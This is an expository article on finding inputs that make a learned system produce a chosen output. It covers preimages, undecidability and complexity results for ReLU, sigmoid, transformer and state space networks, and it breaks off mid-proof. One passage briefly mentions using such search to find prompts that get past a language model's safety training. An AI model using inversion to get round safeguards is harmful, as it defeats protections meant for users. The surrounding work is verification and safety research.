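# Finding inputs that make a learned system produce a chosen output: limits, interval methods and guided search

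## The problem: from a wanted output back to an input

It is usually easy to find out what a computing system does with a given input, because you can run it. The inverse problem is to find an input that produces a chosen output, or any output in a chosen class, or to prove that no such input exists. The system may be an ordinary program, the controller of a vehicle or a trained neural network. The chosen output may be a wrong label, a collision in a simulator or a particular sentence. Different fields study this problem under different names, including network inversion, preimage computation and falsification, which means searching for an input on which a system violates a stated requirement.

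The question is harder for trained systems. A programmer who wrote a branch of code usually has some idea of which inputs lead to it, but nobody wrote the behaviour of a trained network, which depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by an optimisation procedure.

### Target sets, preimages and witnesses

Write the system as a function f from a set X of inputs to a set Y of outputs. The outputs one wants to reach form the *target set* T, a subset of Y; a single wanted output is the case where T has one element. The *preimage* of T is the set of all inputs that f maps into T:

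f⁻¹(T) = {x in X : f(x) in T}

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that steers a car. The preimage of the action "drive left" is the set of car positions at which the network chooses that action. A *witness* is an input that someone has run on the system itself and confirmed to give an output in T. Several methods search an approximation of the system, so the inputs they return are only candidates until someone tests them on the real system.

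Defining the problem includes choosing X, which Zhang and colleagues restrict to a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. Forets and Schilling (2023) point out in *The inverse problem for neural networks* that without limits, the preimage under a typical network is unbounded. It can then include useless inputs, such as an image with a pixel a million times brighter than white.

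Many of the methods apply to *ReLU networks* in particular. Each unit in a layer of a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed simple function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The input space of a ReLU network divides into regions within which no unit switches between zero and positive output. In each region, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

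### Why there is rarely an inverse function

An inverse function f⁻¹, which takes an output and returns its input, exists only if every output comes from exactly one input. Most systems fail this condition because some outputs come from more than one input, some come from none, or both.

Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, call the inverse problem ill-posed because a given output can generally be produced by infinitely many inputs. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) states that a network with more inputs than outputs usually has infinitely many solutions. Weber (2021), in *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs*, uses "inverse" for the set of all inputs that produce a given output, which is the preimage of a one-element target. Where no input produces the target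 exactly, Weber accepts an approximate inverse, an input whose output is tolerably close.

Language models are a partial exception. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard transformer language models map different prompts to different hidden states, the vectors of numbers a model computes internally. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same hidden state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to output distributions, the probabilities the model assigns to the next piece of text, with the reservation that the proof assumes real numbers while real models compute in finite precision. Different prompts can still produce the same text, so a search for a prompt that produces the reply "yes" has a great many solutions.

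Some outputs may have no input that produces them. A function is *surjective* if it reaches every element of Y. In *Spurious Valleys and Clustering Behavior of Neural Networks*, Pollaci describes neural networks as typically non-surjective, but this depends on the architecture. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask which architectures are surjective for almost all weight settings (all except a set of measure zero). The building blocks of GPT-style models meet this condition, but plain two-layer ReLU networks do not.

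The second result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Such a block adds its input back to what it computes, g(x) = h(LN(x)) + x, where LN, layer normalisation, rescales any vector to a standard size. Since LN(x) is bounded, the length of h(LN(x)) never exceeds some R for any continuous h. An input x produces the output y exactly when x = y − h(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies in the ball of radius R around y, so it defines a continuous map from that ball into itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map sends at least one point to itself, and that point is an input with output y.

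Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training cannot, in theory, remove harmful outputs from such models. Their argument does not directly cover typed prompts, though, because it concerns inputs that range over all real vectors, and a typed prompt can supply only the vectors of a finite vocabulary.

### Deciding, finding, describing

The inverse question covers three tasks, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

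*Deciding* means determining whether a witness exists, i.e. whether the preimage is nonempty. *Finding* means producing a witness. *Describing* means giving the whole preimage, as a formula or a list of regions. Finding a witness settles the decision when the answer is yes. A complete description settles it either way, since an empty description proves the target unreachable.

Knowing that an input exists does not necessarily make it easy to find. Brouwer's theorem, as used above, shows that an input exists but not where it is. Jiang and Haghtalab note that surjectivity does not guarantee that anyone can find the input with a feasible amount of computation or information. Knowing that there is only one answer does not help much either. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the case where a language model's hidden states determine the prompt uniquely, and locates the difficulty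 in computing the prompt efficiently. Deciding whether a solution exists is nearly enough to find one when a procedure can decide the question for any box of inputs, because one can repeatedly halve the box and keep a half that still contains a solution. An existence theorem alone does not provide such a procedure.

Describing the whole preimage, the set of all inputs that produce a wanted output, is harder still. For a ReLU network and a target with flat sides, Forets and Schilling show that the preimage is a union of polyhedra, flat-sided regions that linear programming can compute exactly. The number of polyhedra can grow like 2 to the power kn for a network of k layers with n units each, so three layers of ten units already allow for about a billion. The underlying difficulty, according to Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network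 Preimage Bounds*, is that the problem is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, when even finding one is difficult.

Much of the practical work therefore only approximates the preimage. An *over-approximation* is a set guaranteed to contain the whole preimage, and an *under-approximation* is a set guaranteed to lie inside it. Either can be enough. For example, Zhang and colleagues train a small network to assign points of a square to four parking lots, and ask whether it picks the first lot for at least 90% of that lot's area. An under-approximation that covers 90% of that area proves that it does, even if the preimage's exact border is unknown.

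### What access allows

A *black box* is a system that one can run on chosen inputs but whose inner workings one cannot see. One can only try inputs, look at the outputs and use the results to choose what to try next. Any input that produces the wanted output is a witness. Failed attempts give little information about the inputs nobody tried, and some inputs always remain untried if X is infinite.

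*White-box access* means knowledge of the system's formula, code or weights. With it, one can analyze a whole region of inputs at once and sometimes prove that none of them produces the wanted output. One can also compute the *gradient*, a list with one number per input variable that gives how fast the output changes when that variable changes slightly. The gradient shows which direction to move an input to bring its output nearer the target.

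The difficulty of the problem can depend on the kind of access one has to the model. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm reconstructs a prompt exactly, in time proportional to the prompt's length. It requires the model's hidden activations, which a user who sees only the reply does not have.

When a system is closed or slow, one can search a *surrogate* instead. This is a model that takes less compute to run, trained on input-output pairs collected by running the system on a sample of inputs. The surrogate can be inspected and has gradients even when the original system lacks both properties. But it is wrong for some inputs, and a search for extreme outputs tends to land on them. Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, mention one remedy from the earlier literature, which is to look for solutions near the surrogate's training data.

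### Why people ask

Software testers want inputs that drive a program to outputs their existing tests never reach. In safety work, the target set usually contains outputs to avoid, and a system is safe on X exactly when the preimage of the unsafe outputs is empty. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) find safe regions for a controller by working backwards from the states it must avoid and over-approximating their preimage. A starting state outside the over-approximation cannot lead to those states. The paper also uses the algorithm to detect inputs unlike those a network was built for.

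Preimages also help to explain a model. Forets and Schilling trained a small ReLU network on 100 samples of the parabola x²/20, with x between −20 and 20, and then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data. For the true parabola, these inputs form two symmetric intervals, from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. For the network, the intervals were from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The network's output therefore rose on both sides, as the parabola does, but without the parabola's curvature or symmetry. Running the network forwards would have shown this only to someone who already knew which inputs to try. Forets and Schilling also computed the preimage of all outputs of zero or below and found it empty, which proves that this network's output is always positive. Saad and Wunsch use inversion to extract readable rules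 from a network in *Neural network explanation using inversion* (2007). *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) uses preimages to study which differences between inputs a network ignores.

Some of the behaviour found this way is unintended. Suhail and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces images, until a classifier gave the requested label to more than 95% of the generator's images. The images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier still labelled them with confidence. With language models, the search is over text. The goal may be to find a prompt that gets past a model's safety training or, as in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, words for something the model picked up in training without anyone noticing.

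Two related problems have similar names but different unknowns. "Model inversion" attacks are attempts to recover a model's training data, and model extraction is an attempt to recover its weights.

### Early work on network inversion

The technique is about as old as back-propagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, which adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the output error. In *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams (1986) held the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead. The demonstration used a tiny network that turned the letters of seven words into sounds. Run backwards, it spelled words from their sounds, and it settled on the right vowel once the following consonant had arrived. Lu and colleagues credit Linden and Kindermann with an independent rediscovery. *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (Rossen,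 1990) offered a direct formula in place of the stepwise search. *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) surveyed many methods, including evolutionary ones that find numerous inputs at once. In the same year, Lu and colleagues let the user specify which of the many solutions to return, for instance the one nearest a chosen point.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

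A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough for an exact solution, and the methods of later sections can then be compared on the same numbers. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 1, so X is the unit square. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = h1 − h2

and the target set is f ≥ 0.5. The unit h1 is positive above the falling diagonal of the square, where x1 + x2 > 1, and h2 is positive below the rising diagonal, where x1 > x2. The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles of equal area, with one formula for f in each.

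| Triangle | Positive units | f | Where f ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | none | 0 | nowhere |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 > x2 | h2 | x2 − x1 | nowhere, since f is negative |
| x1 + x2 > 1, x1 ≤ x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 |
| x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 | h1 and h2 | 2·x2 − 1 | x2 ≥ 0.75 |

Two triangles contribute, and their conditions merge. If x1 ≤ x2 and the sum is at least 1.5, then x2, the larger of the two, is at least 0.75. If x1 > x2 and x2 ≥ 0.75, then the sum exceeds 1.5. So the preimage consists of exactly those points of the square that satisfy both

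x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and x2 ≥ 0.75.

The inputs that give the wanted output form a four-sided region with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.75). The point (0.8, 0.9) is a witness, with h1 = 0.7, h2 = 0 and f = 0.7. The point (0.9, 0.7) satisfies the first condition but not the second, and gives f = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

We can find the area by cutting the region into horizontal strips. The strip at height x2 runs from x1 = 1.5 − x2 to x1 = 1, so its width is x2 − 0.5. This width grows linearly from 0.25 at the bottom to 0.5 at the top, over a height of 0.25, so the area is 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 3/32.

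Even this network has no inverse function, because f = 0 at every point of the first triangle in the table, which covers a quarter of the square. The maximum of f is 1, reached only at the corner (1, 1), so no input gives an output above 1.

A black-box tester who draws inputs uniformly at random from the square hits the target with probability 3/32, about 9.4%, and needs about 10.7 draws on average. This search is easy, but the number of draws needed depends heavily on the target. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives an area of 3(1 − t)²/8. At t = 0.9, the share of successful inputs falls to 0.375%, or one draw in about 267.

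## Why no general procedure exists

A page of algebra was enough to describe the whole preimage of the network with two ReLU units, but no method can do this for every computing system. Even the question of whether a witness exists is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every program and every target set.

The proof for programs does not automatically cover trained systems, which are a narrower class. For some kinds of network, the question is also undecidable. For others, an algorithm exists but may take impractically long to run. For networks built from sigmoid units, nobody knows whether the question is decidable.

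### Reduction from the halting problem

The proof rests on the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding from a program's text whether the program will ever stop. The proof that this problem is undecidable goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose that a program H always determined correctly whether a program stops when it runs on its own text. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text, runs H on it, and loops forever if H's answer is "stops" but stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D. Therefore H cannot exist.

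To get from there to the inverse question, take any program M that runs without input, and define a function on the whole numbers:

f(n) = 1 if M halts within n steps, and f(n) = 0 otherwise.

1. This f is an ordinary program that always returns an answer. It runs M for n steps, checks whether M has stopped, and returns 1 or 0.
2. Let the target set be {1}. Some n gives f(n) = 1 exactly when M halts.
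3. A procedure that could decide, for every program and every target set, whether the preimage is empty would therefore decide whether M halts, for every M. No such procedure exists.

For example, let M go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that M never stops. The corresponding f takes a few lines of code, and determining whether it ever returns 1 would settle the conjecture.

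Access to the source code does not help, because the procedure in the argument already receives the full text of f, including M, and may analyse it in any way. The difficulty arises even though f behaves simply, with a value that is either 0 throughout, or 0 up to some point and 1 from then on.

The result rules out a single procedure that works for every program. For one particular program and target, whether any input produces the target has a fixed yes or no answer, and people can often prove which it is. For example, a program that doubles an integer clearly never returns an odd number.

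### What enumeration can and cannot settle

An algorithm can search for a witness by running f on 0, 1, 2 and so on until an output falls in the target set. This search eventually finds a witness if one exists, but otherwise runs forever. The question of whether a witness exists is therefore *semi-decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always confirm a yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

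The method also works for programs that may hang on some inputs, as long as it interleaves the runs. It runs the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on, so that no single run can block the others.

No algorithm can compute, from the text of f, a number B such that the smallest witness, if there is one, is at most B. Otherwise, checking the inputs up to B would decide whether f has a witness, which is impossible in general. So for any fixed rule that sets a search limit, some programs have witnesses, but only beyond that limit. For the same reason, no algorithm can confirm the absence of a witness whenever there is none. If one existed, running it alongside the enumeration would settle every case, because one of the two would always finish.

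### A black box: missing information

A tester who can only run the system has a different problem, because failed trials cannot show whether an untried input would reach the target. Suppose the tester has tried inputs x1 to xk and no output was in the target set T. Pick any untried input x\* and any output y in T, and let g be a system that equals f everywhere except that g(x\*) = y. The observations fit g as well as they fit f, but g reaches the target and f may not. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs does not help, because g would have given the same outputs and the tester would therefore have chosen the same inputs.

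For example, if we divide the unit square into nine by nine equal cells and run the two-unit network at the centre of each, the largest of the 81 outputs is 0.889. A system that never exceeds 0.9 could produce the same results, but this network reaches 1 at the corner (1, 1).

This limit comes from a lack of information about the untried inputs, not from computability, so it would apply even to a tester who had unlimited computing power and could solve the halting problem. Knowledge from another source can supply the missing information. For instance, a guarantee on how fast the output can change (a Lipschitz bound) rules out inputs close to one whose output missed the target by a wide margin.

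Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) generalize this reasoning in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*. They treat a system as a set of possible behaviours, such as input-output pairs, and distinguish two types of requirement. An *obligation* is a requirement that a system cannot violate by gaining behaviours, such as "some input gives an output in T". A *prohibition* is one that a system cannot violate by losing behaviours, such as "no input gives an output in T". Because a test can show that a system has a behaviour but not that it lacks one, they prove that, trivial cases aside, tests can verify only obligations and refute only prohibitions. A single input that produces an output in T therefore verifies that the target is reachable, but no collection of failed tests verifies that it is unreachable.

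The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove a version of this that holds whatever the number of inputs, because a system may give a different output the next time it receives the same input. Someone who has tried every input once can conclude that the target output is unreachable only by assuming that the system is deterministic. Tests cannot confirm this assumption, because determinism is itself a prohibition (no input may have two different outputs).

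Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a language model's computation is deterministic, but programs often pick the next piece of text at random from the probabilities the model produces. One harmless reply to a prompt therefore does not show that the same prompt never produces a harmful one.

### Machines with finitely many inputs

Black-box inversion is decidable for a deterministic machine that has finitely many inputs and gives an answer for each, although people sometimes call it "undecidable". One can run the machine on every input and record the outputs in a table. For any target set, the table then shows which inputs, if any, produce an output in that set.

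Trying every possible input can take too long. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a million runs a second, testing them all would take about 585,000 years, or 585 years with a thousand machines working in parallel.

Language models in use also have finitely many inputs, since they accept only a limited amount of text at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256k tokens (words or pieces of words) as an example of such a limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 256,000-token prompts has about 1.28 million digits. The inverse question is therefore mathematically decidable for such a model, but there are far too many prompts to decide it by enumeration in practice.

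These obstacles call for different remedies. Faster hardware or a more efficient search can help when an enumeration is too long, and access to the weights can supply missing information. When the problem is undecidable, neither remedy works in general, and one has to restrict the class of systems or ask a weaker question.

A problem can be undecidable only if it involves something unlimited, such as inputs of any length or exact arithmetic on real numbers. Mathematical models of neural networks usually include one or both.

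### Sigmoid and tanh networks

For ReLU networks, the exact question is decidable but NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many older networks instead use a smooth function, either the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent tanh, a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. It is not known whether the question is decidable for these networks.

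In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues trace the lack of a general procedure to a question the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can determine whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical words. He asked whether such an algorithm also exists for statements that include the exponential function, and nobody has found the answer.

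An algorithm for Tarski's problem would settle the inverse question for sigmoid networks. A unit that computes y = σ(x) satisfies (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ. The equations for all the units, together with the weighted sums and the target, form a statement of the kind Tarski asked about.

The opposite direction is harder. One has to show that an algorithm for networks would solve Tarski's problem, and so one has to build multiplication and exponentials out of network units. Isac and colleagues start from the identity

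σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln(x), for x between 0 and 1,

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions of the two curves. It yields the logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which networks can do. The logarithm also gives them the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and an earlier theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie implies that this is enough to solve Tarski's problem.

The term ln(1 + x) comes from NLReLU, a less common unit that computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may combine sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, the proof shows only that the inverse question is no harder than Tarski's problem, and it could be easier.

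Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Verisig* that the question is decidable for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture, which concerns the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials, is unproved. A proof would also settle Tarski's problem.

For networks with a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues also prove decidability without assuming the conjecture, under other assumptions they call mild. One is that eᵇ is rational for every constant b that a hidden unit adds to its weighted sum. But a computer stores b as a rational number, and eᵇ is irrational for every rational b except zero. As stated, the theorem therefore excludes almost every network stored on a computer, unless one first changes these constants slightly.

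In practice, a small tolerance removes the difficulty. Suppose the inputs lie in a box and we want to know whether the output reaches a threshold t. We can compute the largest output, m, to any number of digits. If m differs from t, enough digits will show which is larger. If m equals t exactly, no number of digits can establish this, and there is no known general way to recognise such a tie for sigmoid networks. For the two-unit ReLU network, however, exact algebra shows that the maximum is 1, so the target f ≥ 1 is reachable.

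If we allow a tolerance ε, the procedure must answer yes if the output reaches t and no if it stays below t − ε, but may give either answer in between. It then only needs to compute m with an error of less than ε/2 and compare the result with t − ε/2. Ivanov and colleagues call the problem *δ-decidable*, where δ is the amount by which one relaxes the constraints. According to Isac and colleagues, the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks.

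Isac and colleagues show that appending a few units to a network can turn any target set described by linear inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not", into a single threshold condition of the form "output ≥ 0". For example, to require both y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, the added units compute −ReLU(−y1) − ReLU(−y2), which is zero if both conditions hold and negative otherwise.

### Transformer encoders and the tiling problem

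Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, take sequences of tokens as input. Theorists usually allow sequences of any length, so the halting problem can arise again. The simplest case is the *transformer encoder*, which reads a sequence, returns one number, and accepts the sequence if that number is 1. Each layer uses *attention*, in which every position computes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with larger weights for those that match it better. Real models use *softmax* attention, which gives every position some weight. *Hardmax* attention, which is easier to analyse, divides all the weight equally among the best matches.

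In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one sequence, which is the inverse question with the target set {1}. They proved that this problem is undecidable for encoders with hardmax attention whose position information includes each position's number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.

The proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must fill a triangle of any size, with one tile in the top row, two in the next and so on. The puzzle has a finite set of tile types and rules for which types may lie side by side, which may lie one above the other, and which must come first and last. No algorithm can decide whether such a puzzle has a solution, because the rows can record the successive states of a computation.

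One can write a filled triangle as a sequence, row by row. With three rows, the tiles at positions 0 to 5 are

t00, t10, t11, t20, t21, t22,

where the first digit gives the row and the second the column. For each puzzle, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange build a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the sequences that solve it. The first two layers compute the row and column of every position. In the third layer, attention fetches the tiles that each tile has to fit. Its right-hand neighbour is at the next position. The tile below it, if it is in row r, lies r + 1 positions further on: t10 is at position 1, and t20 is at position 1 + 2 = 3. Small ReLU networks then check whether each pair is allowed, and the fourth layer collects the results. The encoder accepts some sequence exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm for encoders would solve every such puzzle.

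The question remains undecidable even if the arithmetic's precision is limited to a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length, because the numbers in the construction are never large.

The theorem rules out a method that is automatic, always correct and always finishes with an answer. It still allows methods that sometimes return "unknown". Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete in this sense. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that there is little work on verifying transformers.

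### What a limit on length or precision restores

Limiting the input's length makes the question decidable for every transformer that a computer can run, since only finitely many sequences remain. Its difficulty then depends on how one measures the size of the problem. If a limit of n tokens counts as n symbols, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange find that the problem is NP-complete. If one writes the limit as an ordinary number, a few digits can stand for a very long input, and the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions one can check in exponential time. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm can exist.

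*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies the complementary problem of proving that no input produces a given output. It considers transformers with two attention layers and one head per layer, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. With bounded input length and finite arithmetic, this problem is co-NP-complete. A single input that produces the output disproves the claim, but there is probably no short certificate that proves it in general.

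Limiting precision makes the problem decidable even when sequences may be arbitrarily long. Suppose that every number in the computation has the same fixed number of bits, as in real hardware, and that the position information repeats after some period. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that a very long accepted sequence then contains stretches that one can remove without changing the result. An encoder that accepts anything therefore accepts a sequence of at most exponential length, so a search up to that length decides the problem, which lies in NEXPTIME. If the position information need not repeat, the problem remains decidable but is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME.

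### Softmax attention, unique hard attention and written-out reasoning

The 2024 proof requires hardmax attention and leaves open whether softmax would make the question easier. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the question is still undecidable for softmax transformers with just two attention layers, even without position information.

Their proof replaces the tiles with Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues show that a transformer can check polynomial conditions on how often each token occurs. For example, one can build a transformer that accepts a text exactly when its numbers of a's and b's solve a² − 2b² = 1. It accepts three a's and two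 b's in any order, since 9 − 8 = 1. This equation is easy to solve, but a general method for finding accepted texts would solve all such equations. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, the case of a single softmax layer is still open.

The question is decidable for *unique hard attention*, where each position attends to exactly one other. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that it is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. On standard assumptions, any algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

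The reason is that some small transformers of this kind accept only very long inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues first consider sequences such as 0000a#0001b#0010c#, in which a binary counter precedes each letter. At every # sign, the transformer attends to the previous # sign and checks that the counter has gone up by one. An n-bit counter thus forces the sequence to contain 2ⁿ blocks. By stacking many rows of such blocks, they obtain transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted sequence has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. At n = 10, an accepted sequence exists but has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, too many to write down.

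These lengths are far greater than the exponential lengths that suffice for the fixed-precision encoders of 2024. The new result also holds with fixed precision, but it concerns a different architecture. The construction by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses *masking*, which restricts each position to earlier ones, whereas the 2024 encoders do not. Text-generating models normally use masking, so the more pessimistic result is closer to them in this respect, though not in its type of attention.

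Models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, known as a chain of thought, are more powerful still. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation that a program can. The construction for arbitrary inputs uses information about the relative positions of tokens. If the input and the reasoning can be of any length, the halting argument applies directly to these models.

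### Recurrent networks and state space models

A *recurrent network* reads its input one token at a time, and its only memory is a fixed-size list of numbers called its state. Isac and colleagues report from earlier work that recurrent networks of sigmoid units can also carry out any computation if arithmetic is exact. The inverse question is therefore undecidable for these networks. It becomes decidable with fixed precision, because a state of D numbers with k bits each can take at most 2ᵏᴰ values. The network is then a finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states, and following its transitions shows which states are reachable. But even a small network with D = 100 and k = 16 has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, which is too many to check one by one.

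*State space models* are a newer alternative to transformers. They also read the input step by step, but update their state by a linear rule. Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that the question is undecidable for them too. Their proof simulates a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. The halting problem for these machines is undecidable. The input to the model is a list of the steps the machine supposedly took. The model adds up the increases and decreases to track both counters, and accepts only if every step was legal and the last one ends in the machine's final state. As with transformers, the result still holds when precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

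This problem is also decidable under certain limits. With a bounded input length, counted token by token, it is NP-complete. With a fixed number of bits, it is PSPACE-complete if the update rule may depend on the current token. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the same rule applies at every step, Alsmann and Lange show only that the problem is NP-hard and lies in PSPACE.

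### Undecidable problems that tools often solve

All these results describe the worst case, and the instances people care about may be much easier. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, studied C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting that captures much of what transformers can learn. It is undecidable whether a C-RASP program accepts only a trivial set of texts. They still translated such programs into a language with good verification tools and tested the result on benchmarks from the literature, such as recognising correctly nested brackets. Learning each program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. The experiment shows that an undecidability theorem alone is a poor reason not to attempt verification, but these programs are tiny compared with a language model, so it does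 not show that the approach would scale.

The table lists what is known under each set of assumptions. Except in the black-box row, it assumes full knowledge of the system.

| System and assumptions | Is the inverse question decidable? | Cost or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any program, unlimited inputs | No, only semi-decidable | Halting problem |
| Black box, infinitely many inputs | Finitely many tests never show absence | Missing information |
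| Deterministic machine, finitely many inputs, every run ends | Yes | At most one run per input |
| ReLU network, exact arithmetic | Yes | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, exact arithmetic | Open; yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true | No harder than Tarski's problem |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, with a tolerance | Yes | NP-complete |
| Hardmax encoder with suitable position information, any length | No | Tiling problem |
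| Softmax transformer with two attention layers, any length | No | Hilbert's tenth problem |
| Unique hard attention, any length | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hardmax encoder, bounded length | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how one writes the bound |
| Encoder without masking, fixed precision, repeating position information | Yes | In NEXPTIME |
| Recurrent sigmoid network, exact arithmetic, any length | No | Can carry out any computation |
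| Recurrent network, fixed precision | Yes | Finite automaton with up to 2 to the power kD states |
| State space model, unlimited or logarithmic precision, any length | No | Halting problem for Minsky machines |
| State space model, fixed precision, token-dependent updates | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

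## How hard the problem is for networks where it can be decided

An algorithm can always determine whether some input to a ReLU network reaches the target set, provided linear inequalities describe both the target set and the allowed inputs. The simplest such algorithm checks every possible combination of active units.

### One linear program per pattern

A ReLU unit is *on* when its weighted input is positive and *off* when it is negative (at exactly zero, either label works). Fixing which units are on selects one of the regions in which the network is linear. The conditions that keep each unit on or off are then linear inequalities in the input, and so is the target condition. Finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, or showing that none exists, is a *linear program*. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than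 a fixed power of the problem's size.

The network with two ReLU units has four patterns, which correspond to the four triangles of the square. With both units on, the linear program for the target f ≥ 0.5 is

x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2, 2·x2 − 1 ≥ 0.5, with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

The point (0.8, 0.75) solves it, so the target is reachable. With only h2 on, the program requires both x1 ≥ x2 and x2 − x1 ≥ 0.5, so it has no solution. If none of the four programs had a solution, the target would be unreachable.

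A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, so one with 300 units can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that general-purpose solvers also run into this growth in practice, so the plain method works only for very small networks.

### NP-completeness and the reduction from 3-SAT

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, then every problem in NP has one. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists for NP-complete problems (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

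Katz and colleagues stated that the inverse question for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This is correct, but each half of their proof had a gap. Sälzer and Lange closed both gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They published a first version of the correction as *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

The first half of the proof must show that solutions are easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and they did not show that there is always a solution with few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are on, using one bit per unit, and check the guess with a single linear program. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length, so if any input solves the problem, one that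 is short enough to write down does too.

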